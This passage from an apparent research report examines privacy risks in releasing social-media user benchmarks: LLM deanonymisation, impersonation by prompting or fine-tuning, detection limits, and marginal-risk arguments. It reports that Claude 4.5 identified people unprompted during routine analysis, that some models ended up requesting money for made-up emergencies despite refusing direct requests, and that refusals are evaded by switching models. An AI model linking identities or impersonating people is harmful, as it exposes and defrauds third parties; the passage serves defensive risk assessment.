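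This defence is fair but limited. The AI interviewer had also assured people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", and some participants may have taken this as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Most social media benchmarks couldn't use Anthropic's defence, because the users they model never agreed to be in the data.

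### What happens when most targets have no match

Every experiment in the table of results assumed that each target had a match among the candidates. Real attackers can't assume this. Many Reddit users have no LinkedIn page, for example, and an attacker who searches for one of them may name the wrong person.

The Hacker News result shows how much this matters. If an attack has 45.1% recall at 99% precision, it makes a wrong guess on about 0.46% of queries (0.451 / 99), where a query is one search for one target. Suppose that rate holds whether or not the target has a match:

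| Share of queries with a true match | Right guesses per 100,000 queries | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,100 | 456 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,510 | 456 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 451 | 456 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 456 | 9% |

If 1 in 100 targets has a match among the candidates, about half of the attacker's guesses would be correct. The true figure could be lower, because the attack often picks the right person when they are among the candidates, which leaves less room for a wrong guess than when there are only lookalikes. In the Hacker News test, the attack guessed wrongly on about 0.83% of the targets that it failed to identify. If that rate applied to targets without a match, precision at 1 in 100 would be about 35%.

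Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of queries with a true match, R is recall, W is the share of matchable queries that get a wrong guess, and F is the share of unmatchable queries that get any guess. The table above sets both W and F to 0.46%.

To measure F, the team added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match to the split-history experiment. They found that even if only 1 query in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still have at least 9% recall at 90% precision. This result is much more alarming than those in the table, mainly because their attacker raises the threshold as matches get rarer, while the threshold in the table is fixed.

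The evidence for the 9% figure is weak, however. To reach 90% precision when matches are that rare, the attack could make only about one wrong guess per million unmatchable queries, and a test with 5,000 such queries can't measure a rate that low. The test shows only that about 9% of the matchable users scored higher than all 5,000 unmatchable ones. Zero wrong guesses in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, which would put precision near 1.5%. The paper warns that its estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. Still, some users are probably distinctive enough for a very cautious attacker to find.

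Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the Hacker News experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extrapolating the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, again assuming that every target has a match.

For a benchmark, the share of queries with a match depends on which way the attacker is working:

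- **From a person to the benchmark.** A stalker who wants to know whether a former partner is in the data will nearly always be looking for somebody who isn't there. The base rate protects users here, unless the attacker already knows that the person is included. Publishing the rules for choosing users weakens this protection, since it helps people work out who is in.
- **From the benchmark to a person.** Somebody who takes each record and asks whose it is starts from an account with a real owner. The only question is whether the owner also appears in the second collection, and if that collection is the whole web, many owners will. The base rate gives much less protection.

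A deanonymisation attack with low precision can still do harm. An attacker with 900 names, half of them right, can check the list by hand. The people wrongly named may face harassment over posts they never wrote.

### Authorship verification

Some user-level benchmarks directly measure a skill that helps with linking accounts. Davoudi and colleagues tested models on authorship verification (deciding whether a given user wrote a post) and scored them with weighted F1. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for "this user wrote it" and "somebody else did", weighting each by its number of posts.

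GPT-4 averaged 84.5 out of 100 over 15 settings, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro (75.5) and DeepSeek-V3 (75.1). It averaged 94 when the other posts came from random strangers, but only about 80 when they were on similar topics, so a good part of its skill is recognising what a person talks about. This is still useful to an attacker, because someone with two accounts may well discuss the same topics on both. GPT-4 also scored 85 on posts written after its training, so it wasn't just remembering them.

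GPT-4's precision averaged 85% and its recall 94%, but half the posts in each test were meant to be the user's own. At that proportion, these scores mean it wrongly accepted about 16% of other people's posts. An attacker who checked one post from each of 1,000 accounts would get about 160 false alarms and perhaps one true match.

An attacker can check more than one post per account. GPT-4 would accept about 19 of 20 posts from the right account and about three of 20 from a stranger's, so the two accounts would be easy to tell apart. Checking more posts helps less if the stranger writes about the same subjects, because the model is then likely to make the same mistake on post after post.

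Current models are probably better at deanonymising accounts than the ones tested. A public benchmark for authorship verification also encourages developers to improve their models at that task, which could expose people who are not in the data. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what users said and suggest adding writing style as a next step.

### Running the test on a benchmark

The published attacks suggest several precautions for a releaser's own test.

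**A releaser should count refusals separately from abstentions.** Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" among the scientists. An abstention suggests that the transcript wasn't identifying enough, but a refusal only shows that the model has a safeguard, and an attacker can switch to a model without one. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. A releaser should therefore check the agent's search results as well as its answers.

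Deanonymisation tests should cover models with and without web search. Without it, three models with downloadable weights named between 15% and 28% of the people in Wen and Li's study, so removing a benchmark's users from search engines wouldn't stop these guesses.

**The tests should include ordinary research tasks.** Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that had one person in common and asked for a routine analysis, without mentioning identities. Claude 4.5 linked the person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. The task was easy, since each table had only ten rows, but the results suggest that well-meaning recipients could identify users by accident. Having recipients promise not to identify users wouldn't prevent this.

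**It is better to test on volunteers if possible.** Ko and colleagues could confirm one identification in a set of chatbot logs because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. A releaser could recruit pseudonymous users who agree to the attack and say afterwards whether it identified them. The sample would be small and might miss the people who care most about anonymity, but it would include some who were trying to hide their identity.

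**A test that identifies nobody does not prove that the risk is zero.** If an attack on 300 test users identifies none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a benchmark of 13,350 users, like that of Schwager and colleagues, that would be about 130 people.

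## Testing whether the data helps someone impersonate a user

Impersonation is the main risk for people who post under their real names, such as the 383 verified users studied by Davoudi and colleagues. Pseudonymous users face it too, since their readers know them only by what they write.

To test for impersonation, a releaser can have a model write as a user, with and without the user's record, and compare how often people accept the results as genuine. The releaser needs both versions because a model can write a passable post while knowing almost nothing about the person.

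### Three ways to make a model write like one person

The simplest way to impersonate a user with a language model is to put examples of their writing in the prompt, which takes no technical skill. Published tests have used between 5 and 50 examples, and many user-level benchmarks hold about that many posts per user.

In retrieval, a program searches a larger archive of the person's past messages for passages close in meaning to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt. The model can then draw on what the person has said about the subject before. The two main chat studies used archives of 72,652 and 434,085 messages, counting both sides of each conversation. A benchmark record of 30 or 50 posts contains very little to search.

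Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the person's texts so that it picks up their style. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on about 75 of one person's emails got nearly the same word-overlap scores as models trained on several hundred. Human evaluators rated more than half of the emails from the 75-email models as genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. The training takes a few hours on a $1,200 graphics card, and the finished model can write a 200-word email on a laptop in about 20 seconds.

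Few benchmarks include 75 long texts by one user, but a benchmark with thousands of users can partly make up for that. Schwager and colleagues trained a model on other users' replies, and it then needed only a handful of examples from a new person. Iofinova and colleagues also expect that training on several similar writers first would reduce the amount of text needed from the target. A release could therefore help someone imitate people who aren't in it.

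### Tests with human judges

Davoudi and colleagues had four models imitate each participant. Each model wrote five tweets per participant, using the participant's bio, follower counts and 50 real tweets. The team told participants that AI had written the tweets and asked how likely they would be to write each one. Out of 60 tweets per model, participants rated 44 as "probably me" or "definitely me" for both Gemini and Llama, 41 for GPT-4o and 39 for DeepSeek, or between 65% and 73%.

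These figures are hard to interpret. Each participant also rated two of their own real tweets, and the team dropped 7 of the 19 participants because they had not rated those tweets as likely to be theirs. Since the remaining 12 had to pass this check, their ratings of real tweets are not a fair baseline for the 65% to 73%. The dropped participants may have been careless or unsure about their own tweets. Also, a tweet that someone might have written would not necessarily fool their friends.

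*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested friends with the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person, then picks the real one. Each round has a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges can't just ask about shared memories. When all the players were people who knew one another, judges picked correctly in 17 of 30 rounds.

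The team then built a system to impersonate the lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Its prompt contained a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality test, a description of the author's writing habits, and 50 passages retrieved from 11 years of messages. The judges were 20 of the author's friends, who did not know that an AI was involved.

- **The system against a friend.** Both tried to pass as the author, and judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.
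- **The system against the author.** Judges chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, so the system fooled them in 7.

Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). At the 5% level, a result would be significant only if judges agreed in at least 9 of 10 rounds or 15 of 20. The 95% interval for how often judges picked the real author runs from 43% to 82%, so the imitation could be perfect (50%) or friends could detect it four times out of five. The author was also chatting in two rooms at once, which may have made him sound less like himself.

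The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One judge called the system incompetent, and it did not push back as the author would have. Another judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had travelled together. The system received the same exchange but didn't engage with it.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. Its 114 participants had three-minute chats with someone they knew, or with a model imitating that person, and then judged whether they had been talking to a human. The models imitated 12 people in all. The participants knew the purpose of the study.

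| Chat partner | Chats in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the fullest message history, with memory | 44.4% |
| The same model without memory | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an example chat in the prompt and memory | 25.0% |
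| GPT-4o, with an example chat in the prompt and memory | 5.4% |

"Memory" here is a retrieval system that sorts summaries of past events into a hierarchy. It added only about two percentage points overall, less than the margin of error, but it did raise ratings on questions about the person's life. Shi and colleagues stress that a model made with 500 examples and less than $5 of computing can be enough to impersonate someone. But that model did no better than Claude with a single example chat, and judges rejected it three times out of four. The amount of text seems to matter a lot.

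Even friends and siblings were easy to fool if they rarely texted the person. Judges who texted with the person often were better at spotting the model, and so were judges with more experience of AI.

In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues compared how well a volunteer's acquaintances and strangers could tell the volunteer's real answers from imitations. The volunteer gave the researchers ten years of private messages, which they used to build five imitators on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The judges saw the real answer to a question mixed in with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

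Seven acquaintances, all friends of the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the real answer first most often, significantly ahead of the best imitator (p = 0.006). Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, clearly preferred one imitator's answer to the real one. That imitator used retrieved memories but no fine-tuning, and the acquaintances ranked imitators of this kind last. The strangers presumably favored answers that sounded sensible for someone with that profile, since they could not know how the volunteer writes.

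These results come from one volunteer and 12 judges. But strangers and acquaintances disagreed so sharply that testing only on strangers, who are much easier to recruit, could lead a releaser to badly overestimate how well a model imitates someone.

### Tests scored by programs

Automatic tests mostly show weaker imitation. On the Chinese microblog part of TwinVoice, Du and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the user's real reply 54% of the time and GPT-5 47%, compared with 25% for guessing. Writing a reply was harder, and the best models averaged about 2.8 out of 5 on the microblog and under 1.7 on Telegram. They were best at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling facts about the person.

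Du and colleagues conclude that models are still well below humans, but the comparison covers only 50 microblog items. GPT-5 got 60% of them right, and a majority vote of three human annotators got 66%, a difference of three items. The annotators presumably didn't know the users, so the result shows only that GPT-5 came close to strangers who had read the same history.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a model can predict what a person thinks. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, they gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 survey questions and had it answer new questions as that person. Accuracy is 1 − (average gap between the model's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale). Correlation measures whether the model can tell people apart, for example by giving higher answers for people who answered higher.

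| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information. The full set of answers helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and none of them did much better. An impersonator who has to guess the target's views on a new subject will therefore often get them wrong. The study didn't test writing style, which an impersonator may need more.

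Two other teams did look at style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five texts by an ordinary author and a summary of a sixth, and had them write the sixth. They then used authorship models to test whether the results looked like the author's own work. Across more than 400 authors, the imitations came closer for news articles and emails than for blogs and forum posts, and adding more examples helped only a little. Of these genres, forum posts most resemble the content of most user-level benchmarks, so the result is mildly reassuring.

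In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies as 250 X users, 492 Reddit users and clusters of Bluesky users. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time even after they tuned the models' prompts and training.

In their step-by-step results, giving the model a written description of the user made almost no difference to detection. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding retrieved posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Schwager and colleagues also found that real replies helped a model more than a biography did. Verbatim posts therefore seem to be the most useful field for an impersonator, and they are also the hardest to remove from a benchmark.

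The classifier only separates AI text from human text, so a reply could pass as human without sounding anything like the user. Pagan and colleagues found that the replies that best evaded the classifier were often further in meaning from what the user had written.

### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement comes from how well the judges knew the target. Strangers can only judge whether a text is plausible, while friends can compare it with years of messages. Davoudi and colleagues' participants knew the target better than anyone, but they were not trying to catch a fake, so their test was more lenient.

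Longer texts also give a model more chances to reveal itself. If each message has a 5% chance of revealing the model, a single post passes 95% of the time, but a chat in which the model sends 14 messages, the average in the rounds against a friend, passes only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). Real mistakes aren't independent, but length still matters because repeated greetings and emojis only become suspicious over several messages. A fake social media post is usually short, and its readers can't question it.

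Different methods help with tests of style and tests of opinions. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped most with questions about opinions. When asked about films, for example, the fine-tuned model replied in the right tone but named only genres, while the retrieval model named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Combining the two methods worked best.

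The results on fine-tuning also seem to conflict. It helped a great deal in IMPersona but had mixed effects for Pagan and colleagues, probably because the starting models differed. Shi and colleagues started with a version of Llama trained to be a helpful assistant, and found that such models sound too polished and enthusiastic unless fine-tuned. Pagan and colleagues also saw gains from fine-tuning assistant models. The models that fine-tuning made easier to detect were mainly those without assistant training.

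Finally, all four tests with human judges used old models, from 2024 or early 2025, and some were very small. There is some evidence that newer models would do better. On the TwinVoice microblog task, accuracy rose from 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4, though Peng and colleagues saw no such gain on survey answers. Desai and colleagues showed that current models can often name a Reddit user from one comment, so they may well grasp individual style better than any model in the four tests. Recognising a style is easier than writing in it, but a releaser should still treat the published rates as a rough lower bound.

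### The case that detection and law fall short

Iofinova and colleagues argue that researchers and lawmakers have neglected this risk. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone with a modest computer can now fine-tune an open model on one person's writing.
2. This makes existing harms worse. A scammer can write to a target in the style of a friend, and a bully can send an employer a rude resignation letter in the victim's name.
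3. Detectors won't catch the messages, because they are short and because fine-tuning moves a model's output away from the patterns that detectors look for.
4. The laws on deepfakes mostly cover images, audio and video.
5. Safeguards inside the models are weak, and nobody can add new ones to open models that people have already downloaded.

For the last point, they tried four harmful requests on five models, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku offered meaningful resistance. Shi and colleagues found much the same in 2025. Every model they tested could end up asking for money for a made-up emergency, although many refused direct requests to do so.

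Iofinova and colleagues argue that the threat of impersonation is credible enough to act on, and that the person whose style is copied becomes a second victim. They are answering the objection that fraud was already easy, so imitating a person's style doesn't make it worse. The point about the second victim is a good one, but they don't report how many more people a message in the right style would fool, which is the figure a releaser would most like to have.

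Another objection is that cryptographic signatures can prove who sent a message. The reply is that few people use signatures, and that a bully who knows the victim may have access to the victim's devices. This seems right for private messages, but it matters less on social media, where a fake post from a new account already lacks the real account's history.

**Detection.** In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested something close to the third step. They fine-tuned models on 800 or 2,000 random tweets, at a cost of between 3 cents and $26, and had the models write about controversial topics. The models were meant to sound like Twitter users in general, so the study doesn't show how well they could imitate one person.

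Under ideal conditions, a trained detector identified up to 99% of tweets from ordinary models, but it did much worse on the fine-tuned ones. Its performance fell sharply again when the defender had no access to the attacker's model, as is normal. Human judges, from a pool of 250 recruits, were right about tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o only 54% of the time. Fine-tuning had nearly removed the obvious signs of ordinary GPT-4o, which used far more emojis than people do and wrote longer tweets.

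The 70% to 80% accuracy that Pagan and colleagues report doesn't contradict this, because they trained and tested their classifier on output from the same models. Even 80% would be too low for a platform to act on. If 1 reply in 100 were fake and the detector were right 80% of the time on both real and fake replies, only about 4% of the replies it flagged would be fake.

The claim about automatic detection holds up well, but people who know the victim detect impersonation better than software does. Judges in IMPersona reliably exposed models by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment. Asking "are you an AI?" did not work. Asking about current events is probably less reliable now, since models with web search can look up the news. Asking where someone is should still work unless they post about it.

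Iofinova and colleagues describe the law as of early 2025. They note that the EU AI Act defines deepfakes as image, audio or video content, and covers imitation in text only when the text informs the public on matters of public interest. They call this a prohibition, but the Act requires people to disclose that AI generated the text. In the US, they cite a federal rule against posing as a business, and a California law on digital replicas that covers voice and likeness but not writing style.

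This shows only that AI-specific law leaves out most private text. Other laws still apply. Fraud is illegal however the fraudster writes the message. Since 2011, California's penal code has also made it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The remaining gaps are in enforcement and in cases where somebody copies a person's style without a clear intent to do harm.

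### Documented cases

Iofinova and colleagues generated the harmful emails in their paper themselves, in the style of two Enron employees. They don't report a real case of somebody training a model on a private person's writing to impersonate them. Shi and colleagues, and Wellyanto and colleagues, also argue from what their systems can do.

Criminals impersonate private individuals in text without needing to copy their style. In the "Hi Mum" scam, the scammer knows nothing about how the recipient's child writes, but texts from an unknown number, claims to be that child with a new phone, and asks for money. Australia's consumer regulator reported more than 1,150 victims in the first seven months of 2022, who lost A$2.6 million.

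The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare, because victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote a message or what data it was trained on. Wellyanto and colleagues also note that people in everyday conversation assume others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that friends catch in a game might pass unnoticed in real life. However, their system relied on an autobiography and a personality test that its target had supplied. An attacker would lack these, but the LLM-written biographies in some benchmarks are a fairly close substitute.

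### A test that a releaser can run

The published studies suggest a design that one team could carry out in a few weeks.

1. **Recruit volunteers.** The releaser finds at least six people with accounts like those in the benchmark, each of whom can bring about seven acquaintances. Testing acquaintances of the benchmark's real users would mean telling them that their friend is in the data.
2. **Build a record for each volunteer.** It should have the same fields and the same number of posts as the benchmark's records. The releaser keeps some of the volunteer's later replies out of it.
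3. **Build the imitators.** One model gets only the bio. A second gets the whole record in its prompt, and this should be one of the strongest current models. A third is an open model, fine-tuned first on the benchmark's other users and then on the volunteer's record.
4. **Collect the imitations.** Each model replies to the same posts that the volunteer answered in the held-back replies. Half the posts should be everyday chat and half should call for an opinion.
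5. **Have people judge them.** Judges see the real reply next to one imitation and pick the real one. Acquaintances and strangers do the same task, and the strangers first read the bio and a few posts, as a new follower might.

The main result is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the imitation. A share of 50% means that judges can't tell the two apart. The record's contribution is the share for a model with the record minus the share for the bio-only model. If strangers pick the bio-only model's replies 45% of the time and the full record raises this to 47%, the record barely helps the model fool strangers.

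The number of judgements each model needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. Telling 35% from 45% takes about 370 judgements per model. Six volunteers with seven acquaintances each, judging ten pairs per model, would supply 420. The true requirement is somewhat higher because judgements by the same person tend to agree. The Personal Imitation Game had 20 rounds, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

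As a simple automatic check, a releaser can also run an authorship verification model on imitations of the benchmark's own users to find those whose style is easiest to copy. Scores for similarity in meaning are probably a poor substitute. Davoudi and colleagues compared four LLMs, and DeepSeek wrote the tweets closest in meaning to the real ones for the 383 benchmark accounts. But participants in the separate user study rated DeepSeek's imitations of them lower than Gemini's and Llama's.

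For pseudonymous accounts, the releaser should add long-time followers as a third group of judges. They have never met the owner but may have read hundreds of posts, and the IMPersona result on texting suggests that this familiarity helps people spot a fake. If followers are hard to fool but strangers are easy, the most likely harm is a fake post or screenshot that spreads beyond the account's usual audience.

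Each model fine-tuned for the test can be used to impersonate a volunteer. Shi and colleagues let the people they imitated control what the models sent, and left out messages from anyone who had not consented. A releaser should do the same, and delete the models and their training files after the test.

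## Judging what a release adds to what is already public

Tests for deanonymisation and impersonation measure what an attacker can do with a benchmark. They don't settle whether releasing it does harm, because the attacker may be able to do the same things without it. For one user and one kind of attacker, the marginal risk is

(p₁ − p₀) × h

where p₁ is the chance that the attacker harms the user if the benchmark is public, p₀ is the chance if it is not, and h is how bad the harm would be. Nobody can measure these precisely, but the formula helps to locate the disagreement. People who favour open release mostly argue that p₀ is already about as high as p₁.

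The same argument is common in debates about AI models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing such a model with the tools people already have, and treats the added risk as minimal if the model only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

### The case for open release

Anyone can read and copy a public post on X or Reddit, and large archives of copies already exist. Lermen and colleagues, for example, started their split-history experiment from dumps of Reddit comments that circulate as free torrents. An attacker who has those dumps has little use for a benchmark with a few thousand Reddit users.

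Keeping the data closed also has drawbacks. Without the test items, other researchers can't check a published score, look for labelling mistakes or run next year's models on the same test. They can't simply collect the posts again either, because some will no longer be available. This hurts researchers at small universities more than platforms and large AI companies, which already have plenty of posts.

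People who work on defences need real user histories too. Khan and colleagues needed the full histories of real Reddit users to show that a small share of posts reveals a person's age or sex. A tool that warns people before they publish such a post would need similar data. Public release also lets others find bad anonymisation, as when Li found the weakness in Anthropic's interview transcripts within a day. That discovery may protect participants in later projects, but it compromised the privacy of people in the transcripts.

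### What an AI agent can find without a benchmark

The best evidence that p₀ is high is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026). It describes an AI agent that starts with a name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, then writes a dossier on the person from sources that anyone can query online. The team ran the agent on about 140 consenting volunteers, 89 of whom read their whole dossier and rated it.

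An average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photos, and cost about $100. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, gives the main ratings:

- Volunteers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.
- About 80% found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to find. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings.
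- 27% thought that disclosure of the contents could do serious harm.
- The median estimate of the human work needed for a similar dossier was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could produce one at all.

The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain. For another, it put together the dates of two relationships and revealed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

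The team also hired three private investigators to compare with the agent. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on matters such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators, who could use their paid databases and AI tools, got 55% of the answers right after about four hours per case, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and got 78% when the team let it spend $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

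The investigators could not phone anyone or visit places, which they might do in a normal case, and seven people is a small sample. The 30 hours is a guess by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living, but it fits the other figures fairly well. At $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times the price of a dossier.

Nearly all the volunteers (97%) found at least one error in the dossiers, and a close check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of claims to be false. The agent mistook a cat's Facebook page, made by its family, for that of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Raters thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do major harm, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

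Paleka and colleagues withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse. Lermen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had made a similar choice earlier. They published their paper, reasoning that any moderately sophisticated actor could already do what they did. But they withheld the code and wrote that the user profiles "should not be made available as research artifacts", even though the profiles were public at the time.

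These two positions are compatible only if ready-made material helps people who lack the skill or patience to assemble it themselves. If that is true of attack code, it is probably also true of an organized file of user histories, which would weaken the defence that "anyone could collect this".

The study does support release for people who post under their real names. A $16 investigation finds much more about them than 50 of their posts would, so p₀ is high with or without the release. The study provides less evidence about pseudonymous accounts, because the agent needs a name to start from. It did find some volunteers' anonymous accounts, which matters if the attacker already knows the person. The "open" sources also included paid databases and services that search past leaks, so much of what anyone can query is information the person did not choose to publish.

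### What a benchmark adds

The easiest part to price is collection. Reddit and X both began charging heavy users of their official interfaces in 2023. One of X's plans from that year cost $5,000 a month for up to a million posts. Taking that as the price, an attacker who wanted to rebuild a benchmark would face roughly these costs:

| Contents of the benchmark | How an attacker could get it elsewhere |
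|---|---|
| 50 live posts by one user | A few minutes of scrolling |
| 13,350 users with up to 30 live replies each, and the posts they answer | One month, $5,000 |
| 18 million posts by 123,829 users, like the pool used by Davoudi and colleagues | 18 months, $90,000 |
| Occupation and interest labels | From an LLM for a few hundred dollars at most, with many errors; by hand for accurate ones |
| Posts that users have since deleted | Only from an archive that happened to keep them |
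| Weekly records of who followed whom in past years | Only from someone who saved them at the time |

Scrapers who ignore the platforms' rules would pay less, so these prices are closer to an upper limit. A typical benchmark of live posts therefore saves an attacker a few thousand dollars and some programming, which matters to an amateur but makes little difference to an organised criminal group.

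The benchmark is also easier to use than the raw posts, because its makers have usually removed bots and inactive accounts and grouped the posts by author. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports interviews with researchers who study Internet traffic, one of whom worried that publishing such data would create "a wonderful target list for the bad guys". A short list also helps with linking, since Lermen and colleagues' attack found more of its targets when there were fewer candidates. This only applies if the attacker has reason to think the target is on the list.

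A benchmark also supplies known answers, which someone developing a tool to link or imitate accounts needs to tell whether a change improved the tool. An attacker can make their own test by splitting accounts in two, as Lermen and colleagues did, so for this purpose the benchmark mostly saves effort. Hand-checked labels are harder to replace. A popular benchmark also draws other developers into improving the same tools.

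The last two rows of the table matter most, because money can't replace what they contain. A user who deletes a post lowers p₀ for that post almost to zero, unless somebody archived it, but a benchmark that still contains the post brings the risk back.

### The baseline changes after release

Nearly every post in a new benchmark may still be online on the day of release, so comparing the benchmark that day with what is already public will show very little marginal risk. If 5% of the accounts close each year, about 23% will have closed after five years (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 3,000 in a benchmark of 13,350 people. The benchmark may then be the only convenient copy of many of these people's posts.

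Attackers also improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that, in general, a comparison at the time of release can't settle how much harm will follow, and recommends testing again after any material change. Developers of AI models can at least decide not to release the next version, but a released dataset already contains everything it will ever reveal, and nobody can recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this irreversibility as the reason pre-release work matters so much for open models. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to personal data.

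Judging each release only by its marginal risk has another weakness. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, warns that a series of releases could each add little risk but together raise the total to a high level. It therefore recommends also considering absolute risk, which is p₁ × h in the formula above. With benchmarks, the first team to publish a set of user histories raises p₀ for everyone in it, so the next team can truthfully say that the data is already public.

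### Replies to "already public"

The discussion so far has been about effort and opportunity. Some critics go further and reject the idea that posts can be used for any purpose just because they are public.

**Practical obscurity** is the protection people get when information about them is technically public but hard to find or put together. The term comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case about whether the FBI had to release its summary of a man's criminal record. The court held that a single compiled summary was different from the separate entries, which might have been available in courthouses around the country. Paleka and colleagues cite a European parallel from 2014, when the EU's top court ordered Google to stop linking a man's name to a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts, even though the notice itself was legal and public.

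A user-level benchmark is a compilation in this sense. However, practical obscurity depends on how hard it is to search for someone's information, and Paleka and colleagues' main finding is that searching has become much easier. People whose names an attacker already has therefore seem to have no such protection left for a benchmark to remove. Pseudonymous users still have some, though less than before, so a benchmark could still harm them.

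Under **contextual integrity**, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, privacy depends on whether information flows as people in a given setting expect, not on cost. To describe a flow, one asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

The user on X who answered a complaint about a pointless meeting sent a joke to an acquaintance and whoever else was reading, and could delete it later. In the benchmark, a research team sends the same joke to anyone who develops language models. The terms have also changed, because the joke is now part of a permanent file used to measure how well a machine can pass as that user.

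A defender of release can answer that outsiders have collected tweets for research since Twitter's early years, so this flow of information is not new. Nissenbaum's theory also allows a new flow if it serves people better than the old one, which good research might. The theory therefore doesn't forbid releases, but it requires a releaser to justify the new use by more than the fact that the old one was public.

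Michael Zimmer's *But the data is already public* (2010) is the best-known objection to justifying a release on the grounds that the data is already public. It concerns "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a Facebook dataset released in 2008. Within days of the release, Zimmer and others worked out that the students in it were at Harvard. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, notes in its section on the dataset that Harvard's ethics board and Facebook had both approved the project, but nobody had asked the students for consent.

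The researchers replied that they had accessed only information that was already available on Facebook. Zimmer (2015), in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, quotes them comparing their work to "sitting in a public square, observing individuals and taking notes on their behavior". But some of the information may have been visible to the research assistants and not to the public, because Harvard research assistants downloaded the profiles and Facebook at the time let students limit their profiles to their own university.

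That point is weaker for X or Reddit, where most posts are visible to everyone. It still applies to private groups, accounts that only approved followers can read, and anything a researcher sees by logging in. Zimmer's wider complaint is that being able to reach information doesn't show that its owner agreed to this use of it, and that applies to every benchmark built from scraped posts. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, in *Privacy in Public*, add that when a platform is sold, the new owner also gets its users' data. Someone who posted on Twitter in 2018 could not have known who would control the site or its data five years later.

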